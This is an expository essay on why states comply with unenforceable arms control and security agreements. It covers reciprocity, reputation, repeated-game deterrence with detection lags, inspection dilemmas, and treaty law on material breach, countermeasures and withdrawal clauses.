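# Reputation and reciprocity as reasons for states to keep security agreements

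## What makes states keep security agreements that nobody can enforce?

A security agreement is a treaty or other undertaking between states that limits weapons, military activity or the conduct of war. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bars nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Other agreements, such as the ban on using poison gas, govern how wars are fought. In each case a government gives up something it could do, and might one day badly want to do, because it values restraint by others. Failing to do what an agreement requires is a breach, which is called defection in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

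Inside a country, someone whose partner breaks a contract can sue, and the police can enforce the judgment. States have nothing comparable. A tribunal can settle a dispute between them if they consent, but the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes explain in *On Compliance* (1993) that a state generally cannot be compelled to accept a ruling on what a treaty means. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, decided about one contested case a year during the Cold War, by the political scientist Simmons's count. The UN Security Council imposed weapons inspections on Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war. The Council cannot do the same to the states with the largest nuclear arsenals, because they hold vetoes.

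Some scholars think that states comply mainly because they feel bound by law. In rational-choice theories, a state acts only in its own interest, and it keeps its word when it expects other states to make it worse off for breaking it. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman groups these expected losses under reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Thompson reviews his theory in *The rational enforcement of international law* (2009).

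### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, each promise to keep no more than 100 missiles, and that A then secretly builds 150.

Reciprocity means that B responds to A's breach by dropping the same restraint under the same agreement, so B also exceeds 100 missiles. A loses its lead, and both states have paid for missiles that make neither of them safer. B can respond this way without a penalty clause in the treaty or anyone's permission.

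Retaliation is a punishment that goes beyond withdrawing the same restraint and also harms the punisher. B might close its ports to A's goods, which hurts A's exporters but also B's own shops and factories. A may therefore doubt that B will carry out the threat. Thompson adds that when many states have signed, all of them would gain from seeing the violator punished, but each would rather that another state did the punishing. Onlookers may also mistake the punishment for aggression, he writes, and punish the state that imposed it.

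A state's reputation is what others believe, from its past conduct, about how reliably it will keep its commitments. A state that breaks an agreement can therefore be hurt by the reactions of states that never signed it. Suppose A violates its missile agreement with B when C is about to conclude a submarine treaty with A. After hearing about the missiles, C demands inspectors in A's shipyards or drops the treaty. C does this to protect itself, not to punish A, and B will do the same the next time it negotiates with A.

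The distinction between reciprocity and reputation used here comes from Downs and Jones (2002), *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*. They define reciprocity as the victim's immediate response to a breach, together with any penalty from the organisation that runs the agreement, and reputation as what follows later, as states in general revise their estimates of the violator. (They would count B's port closure as reciprocity, but it is treated separately here because it causes B an extra loss.) Downs and Jones complain that researchers who find states cooperating without a central authority tend to credit reputation, and then recommend publicising every state's record. But if A stays at 100 missiles only because B would otherwise build more, informing C about A's record will not restrain A.

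Some penalties outside the missile agreement also involve no loss of reputation. B can close its ports while still trusting A to pay for its imports. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty, meaning pressure in an unrelated field to force a change of conduct. They compare it to the sanctions against South Africa in the last years of apartheid, which aimed to change the government's behaviour and were not a response to a broken treaty.

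### When does a breach pay?

Put together, the three mechanisms give a simple decision rule. A self-interested state complies when the gain from breach is no larger than the expected loss from reciprocity, retaliation and reputation together:

gain from breach ≤ expected loss from reciprocity + expected loss from retaliation + expected loss from reputation

"Expected" means that each loss is weighted by its likelihood. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, apply the same test to punishments, which have to hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain. B's response need not match the size of A's breach or the harm B has suffered, as long as it cancels A's gain.

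The numbers in this example are invented. The 50 extra missiles are worth 30 units to A before anyone responds, and B has an 80 percent chance of discovering them. If it does, B will certainly build more missiles and other states will certainly trust A less, but there is only an even chance that B will accept the losses from closing its ports.

| Response to A's breach | Loss to A if it happens | Chance that it happens | Expected loss |
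|---|---|---|---|
| B builds more missiles (reciprocity) | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| B closes its ports (retaliation) | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Other states trust A less (reputation) | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Total | | | 32 |

A would gain 30 from cheating and expects to lose 32, so it complies. Without the damage to its reputation, A would expect to lose only 24, and it would cheat. A modest penalty can therefore decide whether a state complies when the other penalties almost equal the gain from cheating. Detection also matters. If B's chance of discovering the missiles fell to 70 percent, A's expected loss would drop to 28 and it would cheat. Better inspection cannot preserve every agreement. If the missiles were worth 45 to A, it would build them even if discovery were certain, because it would expect to lose only 40.

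No government has figures like these, and the argument risks becoming circular. Whenever a state complies, someone can say that the losses from cheating must have outweighed the gain, and whenever it cheats, that they must not have. Chayes and Chayes argue that no calculation can rigorously answer, without tautology, whether states keep treaties only when it suits them. The rule is useful only when there is evidence other than the decision itself, such as what the leaders wrote at the time, about the gain and the likely responses.

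### The managerial view and the enforcement view

Chayes and Chayes also doubt that calculation lies behind most breaches. In their account, which critics call the managerial view, states tend to comply because long negotiations fit a treaty to its parties' interests, officials follow rules by habit, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law. Most apparent violations come from ambiguous wording, a lack of means, or the time that large changes take. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory, and the Soviet Union put some of them as much as 400 kilometres inside its border, which arguably still counted as the edge. Even the United States and West Germany, which presumably had the will and the ability to control such exports, had suppliers that sold to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons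 spread its cuts over seven years, so a count taken halfway through would have been misleading. If these are the usual causes, threats will mostly not help, but clearer drafting, technical aid, consultation and openness about what each party is doing will. Chayes and Chayes accept that some breaches are deliberate. They treat a later Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, as the one clear case among the many arms control violations that Washington alleged. The treaty survived, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had made progress on future arms agreements conditional on that outcome, which looks much like a penalty.

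Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set out the enforcement view in reply. They argue that an agreement needs more enforcement the deeper it is, meaning the further it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement leaves little to gain by cheating and so needs little enforcement. As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the penalties have to grow too. They illustrate this with two states whose tariffs stand at 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of punishment, but no treaty that cuts them by more than about 37 percent can hold, even if the punishment lasts for ever. Their main example from arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships after the First World War. It was ambitious, and it suffered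 more compliance problems than any other arms control agreement. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Vague drafting explains some of the treaty's problems, but it hardly explains an excess that large, and technical aid would not have prevented it.

The two schools partly agree. Chayes and Chayes expect that an open violation of the ABM Treaty's central ban would have brought a broad hostile reaction and damaged cooperation for a long time, which amounts to an argument from reciprocity and reputation. They also recommend openness partly because a state that expects discovery has less to gain from cheating. Downs and colleagues accept that openness helps but say that it works because discovery provokes a reaction. The history of the naval treaty partly supports them, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations and domestic politics hindered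 a response to those it knew of. The schools disagree mainly about demanding agreements, which a government would have strong reasons to break.

### Why high compliance proves little

It is hard to settle the dispute by counting violations. The international lawyer Louis Henkin remarked that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and others have repeated the claim since. Chayes and Chayes, whose case it might help, point out that nobody seems to have supplied evidence for it, and that it is hard to say what the evidence would be. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for years but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how many violations to count, or out of how many opportunities.

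Even a reliable count of kept agreements would not show why states keep them, because states choose which agreements to sign. Downs and colleagues compare them to school orchestras that make few mistakes after a cut in rehearsals because they have switched to easier pieces. If A never wanted more than 90 missiles, it will keep a cap of 100 regardless of B's arsenal or C's opinion. Under the decision rule, A gains nothing from breach, so it complies even without a penalty.

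Some well-known arms agreements seem to have largely matched what the parties already planned to do. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had planned anyway.

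Other treaties fit the argument less well. START cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated whole classes of missile. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these may be deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but suggest that the cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was coming to an end. That is plausible for START but less so for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A simpler explanation is that fear can sustain a treaty without a penalty clause, since either side could have gone back to building missiles. A threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, so a record without violations is as consistent with a strong deterrent as with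 no temptation to cheat.

Statistical work has not settled whether agreements change how states behave. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used a monetary commitment under the treaty of the International Monetary Fund to ask whether states comply because the commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign it. If treaties only screen, the states that sign are those that would have complied anyway. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that this kind of selection is a real problem but disputes von Stein's estimates and argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain. That last point seems logically right, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. A high compliance rate does not establish constraint either, because screening alone could produce it.

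Compliance means that conduct matches the text of an agreement, which is separate from the agreement's effect, the difference it makes. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An agreement can also have an effect even when a state breaks it. A could break its cap by building 110 missiles and still own far fewer than the 300 it would have built with no agreement.

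The most informative cases are those in which a government had a strong reason to break a promise and the means to do it, but they are rare. Chayes and Chayes report that the political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise serious doubt about keeping it.

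## How does the fear of reciprocal defection hold an agreement together?

A state that cheats on an agreement gains at once, but the other side responds later, so fear of that response restrains only governments that care enough about the future. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose between restraint and defection without knowing the other's choice. In the missile agreement between A and B, each state can keep to the cap of 100 missiles or exceed it. The table lists the value to A of each of the four possible results in one period, in invented units.

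| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| A exceeds the cap | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each state receives T (the temptation) if it alone cheats, R (the reward) if neither cheats, P (the punishment) if both cheat, and S (the "sucker's payoff") if only its partner cheats. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the repeated version, 2R must also exceed T + S, or the two states could do better by taking turns cheating.

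If A and B play only once, A does better by exceeding the cap whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B exceeds the cap too. The same is true for B, so both exceed the cap and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by complying.

Real rivals usually deal with each other more than once. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) asked when self-interested players will cooperate without a central authority, and modelled the problem as a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat. In the repeated game, A has to weigh the 2 extra units it gains by cheating today against the 2 units it will lose in every later period if B responds by exceeding the cap too.

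### How late can the response come?

How much those later losses matter now depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a state multiplies a benefit for each period it must wait. With δ = 0.9, 3 units in the next period are worth 2.7 now, and 3 units in the period after that are worth 2.43.

B also needs time to notice the breach. The detection lag is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery by the other parties. Suppose that A cheats for k periods before B finds out, and that B then exceeds the cap for ever. If A keeps to the cap instead, it receives R in every period, which adds up to

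R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If A cheats, it receives T for k periods and P from then on:

T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + Pδ^k / (1 − δ)

A keeps to the cap when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A gets 3/0.1 = 30 units from keeping to the cap forever, and the value of cheating depends on the lag.

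| Detection lag (k) | δ^k | Total value of cheating | Does A cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | No |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | No |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | No |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.28 | 38.7 | Yes |

The threat deters A only if B discovers the breach within six periods. Deterring a less patient government requires faster detection. With δ = 0.8, B must discover the breach within three periods. A larger temptation also requires faster detection. If T were 9 and δ kept its original value, the threshold would rise to 0.75 and B would have to discover the breach within two periods. A worse arms race makes the agreement easier to keep. If mutual defection were worth −5 to A (and being cheated even less), the threshold would fall to 0.2 and A would comply even if B needed 15 periods to discover a breach.

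Discovery rarely comes on a fixed date. If B instead has the same chance of discovering the breach in each period, the threat deters A as long as that chance is at least one in nine.

S does not appear in the condition because A never receives it when A cheats. B would receive S in every period before it discovered the breach, so B may refuse to sign an agreement that A would keep. The condition also assumes that B can still undo A's advantage after discovering the breach. The response window is the time a state has to act on a discovered breach before it can no longer do so. If A's secret missiles would allow it to destroy B's forces before B could build more, A would never fall from T to P, and the threat of reciprocity would not deter A, however patient A was.

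A known end date causes a different problem. In the last period A has no future cooperation to lose, so it cheats, and so does B. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the first. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, points out that this result depends heavily on perfect information. Even a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational again. Few governments know when their rivalry will end, so this problem is probably minor for most security agreements.

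A more practical objection is that states are not single players. In a 1986 review in *International Organization*, Joanne Gowa argues that Axelrod's work on cooperation understates the influence of what happens inside states and so exaggerates how useful his advice is to them. If A expects B's legislature to refuse to pay for more missiles, for example, A fears a smaller loss from reciprocity.

### Tit-for-tat, permanent punishment and forgiveness

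In the calculation so far, B uses the harshest possible strategy and defects forever after a single breach. Tit-for-tat is milder. A player who uses it starts with restraint and then copies the other player's last move, so one period of cheating brings one period of punishment. It did best in two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran to compare strategies. A forgiving version ignores some breaches at random, for example one in five.

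Milder strategies need faster detection. Under tit-for-tat, A can cheat once and gain 2 units, then return to the cap and accept 0 instead of 3 in the period when B responds. That loss deters A only if δ^k is at least 2/3, which allows a lag of up to three periods. If B forgives one breach in five, A's expected loss falls from 3 units to 2.4, and B has to respond in the next period to deter A. If B forgives one in three, A should cheat even if B responds that quickly.

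| B's strategy | Longest lag that still deters A (δ = 0.9) | What follows one false alarm, if each side responds in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | 6 periods | Both defect for ever |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 periods | The two take turns at defecting |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives one breach in five | 1 period | The feud ends after about 5 periods on average |

The last column shows why forgiveness is useful. Suppose that both states use tit-for-tat and have always kept to the cap, but in period 1 B wrongly concludes from a satellite photograph that A has built extra missiles. B therefore exceeds the cap in period 2. A sees an unprovoked breach and exceeds the cap in period 3. B returns to the cap in period 3 because A kept to it in period 2, but then exceeds it again in period 4 in response to A's breach. Each state now alternates between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 units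 per period instead of 3, and each sees its own defections as responses. A second false alarm during the feud would leave both defecting in every period, with 1 unit each.

Permanent punishment does far more damage, because a single false alarm ends the agreement. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent in each period, the agreement has a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten periods even if neither state ever cheats.

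Forgiveness is risky too, since a rival can exploit it. If B responds only after two breaches in a row, A can cheat in every second period and collect 4 units on average. The best strategy therefore depends on how often alarms are false. Downs and Jones think that most suspected breaches are real, partly because false alarms harm both sides and so both have a reason to reduce them. That seems plausible for missile silos that satellites can count, but less so for activities that look much like civilian work.

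### The problem of renegotiation

Another weakness of permanent punishment is that B may not want to carry it out. Once both states have exceeded the cap, each can expect 1 unit per period forever, worth 10 in total. If they agree to start again, each can expect a total of 30. Even if B is angry, it gains as much from a fresh start as A does. If A expects B to accept one, the threat of permanent punishment will not deter A.

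The harm this does depends on the detection lag. If B discovers a breach after one period, two periods of mutual defection cancel A's gain, and B could plausibly hold out that long before returning to the table. If B discovers it after six periods, the punishment has to last 21 periods. A lag that looks safe in theory may therefore be too long in practice, because the calculation assumes that B is willing to hurt itself for a very long time.

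One solution is a punishment that B would not want to cut short. A could return to its cap while B temporarily stays above its own, giving A 0 and B 5 in each period. A would accept this if refusing meant continued mutual defection. Because A loses more in each period, the punishment after a six-period lag would need to last nine periods instead of 21. This would be politically difficult for A's government, which would have to defend a public humiliation at home and accept a period of military weakness.

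### Agreements with many parties

In what Keohane calls specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equivalent value, so two states can tell fairly easily whether each is getting what it is owed. In diffuse reciprocity, states define equivalence less strictly and may treat a whole group as their partner. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who distinguished economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, from social exchange, where they owe each other something less definite. A state practises diffuse reciprocity when it hosts a monitoring station that mostly protects others, because it expects members of the group to do their share elsewhere. Its willingness to keep hosting the station depends on whether the group as a whole still works.

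Specific reciprocity can produce the feuds described above, and states with different arsenals may quarrel over what counts as equivalent. Diffuse reciprocity avoids much of this, but it relies on a sense of obligation and lets a selfish state benefit without contributing. Keohane concludes that neither is a perfect formula for cooperation, and the institutions he finds that combine some advantages of both are mainly in trade. Rivals who sign an arms treaty because they fear each other have little sense of common obligation, so they rely mostly on specific reciprocity.

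Specific reciprocity gets harder as the number of parties grows. Suppose five states accept the cap of 100 missiles and A breaks it. B has to work out which state cheated and find a response that hurts only A. It may again prefer to leave the punishment to C. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, call the difficulty of punishing violators the sanctioning problem.

Retaliating against only the violator is especially hard in arms control. If A breaks a trade agreement, B can put a tariff on A's goods and leave C's alone. If A breaks an arms agreement and B responds by building more missiles, those missiles can also reach C. If C then builds more too, A's breach has ended the agreement for states that were keeping it. B may foresee this and do nothing, in which case A goes unpunished. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has the same weakness, because a state that resumed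 atmospheric tests in response to a violation would spread fallout over countries that had complied.

Sometimes a state will not respond in kind. Keohane gives the example of the Shiite hijackers who seized an American airliner in June 1985. Under many ethical doctrines, it would have been wrong for the United States to take innocent Shiite hostages in return. A state that refuses on principle to do what the other side has done cannot use reciprocity and has to rely on some other penalty.

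### When inspections expose secrets

Better inspection would shorten the time it takes to detect cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often cannot accept it, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things that would help an enemy.

In their main model, one state, B, may arm in secret, and the other, A, watches it and can respond by building weapons, imposing sanctions or going to war. (They report similar results when both states can arm.) A rewards B for restraint with a better settlement of their disputes. B keeps the deal when the reward it risks, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is at least as large as the expected benefit of arming minus the cost. B loses the reward if its weapons programme succeeds, since everyone then sees the weapons, or if A detects the programme first. If the programme has a 10 percent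 chance of success in each period, and A has a 20 percent chance of noticing a programme that has not yet succeeded, the chance that B loses its reward after one period of cheating is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 percent. If inspectors raise A's chance of noticing to 80 percent, the total rises to 82 percent.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however great B's temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a breach at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so signing would not leave it worse off. In the earlier example, A would build missiles worth 45 units even if discovery were certain, because the terms of that agreement were fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state can offer a larger reward.

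Inspections can also reveal where B's forces are weak. A may then do better by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal, so B, foreseeing this, refuses the inspectors. A deal needs enough openness to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A exploits what it learns. If deterring B requires more openness than that limit allows, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most vivid case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both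 concealing the weapons programmes and protecting his life. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This false alarm had enormous consequences. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model and say that a modest number would not change its results, although a higher number would make a deal harder to sustain. They also argue that full access would have prevented the war, because the American-led Iraq Survey Group later established that the weapons did not exist. But that group worked in an occupied country, so its success is little evidence that Washington, which wanted Saddam gone, would have left him in power after a clean inspection.

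The talks between the world wars allow a better comparison, because the same governments considered limits on several kinds of weapon. They limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could follow without inspections. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military use and tracking them would have required intrusive inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it learned of the shortage. The pattern fits the theory well, although the *Atago* showed that ships were harder to weigh than to count, and the British Admiralty was too confident when it said that spies would readily detect any large excess in tonnage.

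Technology can ease the conflict between openness and security. A proposal similar to SALT failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of the SALT talks to satellites that could count missile silos. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the threat of a response can deter cheating even when discovery is neither certain nor immediate.

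## When does the law let a state answer a breach by suspending its own duties?

If A breaks the missile cap and B builds more missiles in response, both states have more than 100 missiles, and C may not be able to tell which of them broke its word. International law gives B a way to present its missiles as a response. The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and they may end or suspend it only as the treaty or the Convention permits. The United States never ratified the Convention, but the core of Article 60, the Convention's rule on breach, is also customary law, which binds states that have not joined.

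### What Article 60 allows

B may use Article 60 only against a material breach, which is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty, as when A declares that the cap no longer binds it, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The text sets no minimum size for the violation. Under a literal reading, even one missile over the cap is a material breach because the cap is the point of the agreement, but a late annual report probably is not.

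In a two-party treaty, a material breach by A allows B to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. B could suspend the cap, for example, but keep the inspections. The treaty stays in force until B acts. Under Article 45, B loses the right to rely on a breach if it knows of the breach and agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as if it accepts this. B may therefore lose that right if it lets a violation pass without protest. In 1988 the United States told the Soviet Union that it might declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach, and reserved its rights in the meantime.

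The rules are more complicated for treaties with more than two parties. Suppose again that five states have accepted the cap and A breaks it. If the other four all agree, they can suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and A or among all five. If the breach particularly affects B, perhaps because A has aimed the new missiles at B, then B can suspend the treaty without the others' consent, but only in its relations with A. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the four can suspend its own duties towards everyone.

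Disarmament treaties are the standard example for this last rule, since B cannot exceed the arms cap towards A alone. The rule lets B respond without waiting for the other parties, but it also frees B from its promise to C, and C may then suspend its own duties too.

### Notice and delay

Articles 65 to 67 set out the procedure. B must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. Except in cases of special urgency, they have at least three months to object. If nobody objects, B can carry out its plan by sending them a formal document, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. B can revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect, so A still has a chance to avert the response by dismantling the missiles.

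If A objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after 12 months, any of them can request conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding.

This delay weakens the threat of reciprocity. Suppose each period in the repeated game lasts three months. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent punishment deterred A only if B responded within six periods. If A objects on the last day of the notice period, 15 months, or five periods, can pass before conciliation begins. B would then have only one period to discover the breach. The exception for urgent cases reduces the problem, as does a rule that lets B give notice late, in answer to a complaint that B has stopped complying.

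### Who decides whether there was a breach?

B can send its notice without anyone confirming that A breached the treaty. Suppose B misreads a satellite photograph and suspends the cap. A, which has done nothing wrong, sees an unjustified repudiation of the treaty. That is itself a material breach, so A suspends the cap too. Both governments now claim to be acting lawfully, and the result is the same feud that a false alarm causes under tit-for-tat.

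B's suspension is unlawful even if its mistake was honest, but only a court that both states have accepted can give a binding ruling on the matter. Washington and Moscow left disputes under the ABM and INF treaties to joint commissions of their own officials. In arms control, a state can therefore base its response on a disputed fact indefinitely.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to carry out a treaty that it found both sides had breached. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in the 1977 treaty, which Slovakia later inherited, to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment, and Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme on its own territory. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the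 river that October.

Hungary's termination of the treaty failed partly because it came too early. The International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had been free to build the substitute works and broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary had also broken the treaty first, and so had helped bring about the conduct it complained of. The Court also did not accept that both states' failure to perform the treaty had ended it.

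A state that watches its rival prepare to breach a security agreement may have to wait until the breach happens before suspending its own duties, and by then it may have little time left to respond. Negotiators can reduce this risk by banning the preparations as well, as the ABM Treaty did when it barred developing and testing space-based defences as well as deploying them. Litigation is also slow. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the Court gave its judgment almost five years after the Danube was diverted, and in 1998 Slovakia went back to complain that Hungary was not carrying out the judgment.

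### Countermeasures

B may be able to use countermeasures to respond to a breach that is not material, or to put pressure on A in another field. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to bring a violator back to its obligations. It must be temporary and proportionate. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a guide to customary law.

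Any breach that injures B can justify a countermeasure, and B may suspend duties it owes A under a different agreement. For example, B could close its ports to A's goods even though a trade treaty requires it to keep them open. If no agreement requires open ports, closing them is merely unfriendly, which lawyers call retorsion, and B needs no legal excuse.

Before it acts, B must demand that A comply, and it must offer to negotiate. B may act only to make A comply or repair the damage, and it must stop once A has done so. B should also choose, as far as possible, measures it can reverse. For example, it can scrap extra missiles, but it cannot erase what it has learned from a nuclear test.

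A countermeasure must also be commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The International Law Commission illustrates this with a 1970s dispute over air traffic. France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the American response as proportionate, even though the two measures were not equivalent. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that diverting the river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

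A proportionate response can be too small to deter a breach. In the earlier example, A gained 30 units from its extra missiles and B had an 80 percent chance of discovering them, so A must lose at least 37.5 units on discovery to be deterred. If the missiles did 30 units of harm to B, a 30-unit response would not be enough. The arbitrators' tolerance in the air traffic case suggests that B could exceed 30 units somewhat, and damage to A's reputation may make up the rest. Article 60 does not require proportionality, so B can terminate the whole treaty over a small violation of an essential provision.

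A state that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong about the facts. In 1914 Portuguese soldiers killed three Germans at Naulilaa, a post in Angola, and German troops destroyed several Portuguese forts in response. Arbitrators ruled in 1928 that the killings had resulted from a misunderstanding and were not unlawful, so Germany had no legal basis for reprisals. They added that the German response would have been excessive even if the killings had been unlawful.

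The International Law Commission lists some obligations that a state may not suspend as a countermeasure. B may not use force, so it cannot bomb A's missile sites. It may not violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, or other rules from which no state may depart. It must also respect the safety of A's diplomats and keep using any procedure the two have agreed for settling the dispute. Without this last requirement, a state could suspend a treaty and thereby stop a court from examining whether the suspension was valid.

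Countermeasures suit treaties between two states better than arms agreements with many parties. B may direct them only at A, so if B's extra missiles also break a promise to C, they remain unlawful towards C. To justify them to C, B has to rely on the rule in Article 60 for breaches that change every party's position. The Commission left open the controversial question of whether C may take countermeasures when A's breach has injured only B.

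### Leaving without alleging a breach

Many arms control treaties offer a simpler way out. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, reproduces the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons, has a similar clause, but a state that withdraws must also notify the UN Security Council and name the events. Joyner (2012), who asks whether Iran could use this clause, counts the NPT among the treaties whose parties may end their obligations unilaterally. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires six months' notice under *Article IX*.

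Lawyers disagree about how much these conditions restrict a government. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) stress that the right to leave the NPT is qualified, since a party must first decide that such events have occurred. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* cites the legal scholar Schwelb, who accepts that each party interprets the clause for itself but insists that it do so in good faith. Good faith rules out an invented emergency, but nobody has the authority to reject a government's view of its own supreme interests, so the condition mainly restrains governments that care how others will judge their reasons.

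The three options compare as follows for B in a two-party treaty.

| | Article 60 | Countermeasure | Withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B must be able to show | A material breach by A | Any breach by A that injures B | That B has decided its supreme interests are in jeopardy |
| Duties that B may drop | Those in the same treaty | Most duties it owes to A | All those in the treaty |
| Limit on size | None stated | Commensurate with the injury | None |
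| Usual delay | Three months, more if A objects | Time for a demand and an offer to talk | Three or six months |
| Can it be permanent? | Yes | No | Yes |

A withdrawal clause can help the victim of a breach because it lets the victim leave without publishing proof. For example, B may know of A's missiles only from a spy whom it does not want to expose. Most withdrawal clauses do not cover suspension, which mattered in several disputes from 2007 on.

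The same clause lets a state leave when nobody has broken the treaty. Leaving openly is less dangerous than cheating in secret because it warns the other side. If A announces its departure, B can be ready to exceed the cap on the day A does, so A never gets the 5 units per period it would get by cheating while B complied. A instead goes from 3 units per period to 1, which makes sense only if its interests have changed or it expects to win the race.

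The United States seems to have withdrawn from the ABM Treaty because its interests had changed. In December 2001 it gave six months' notice without alleging a Russian violation. It wanted defences against smaller hostile states and accepted that Russia would be free to build defences too. When the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never entered into force.

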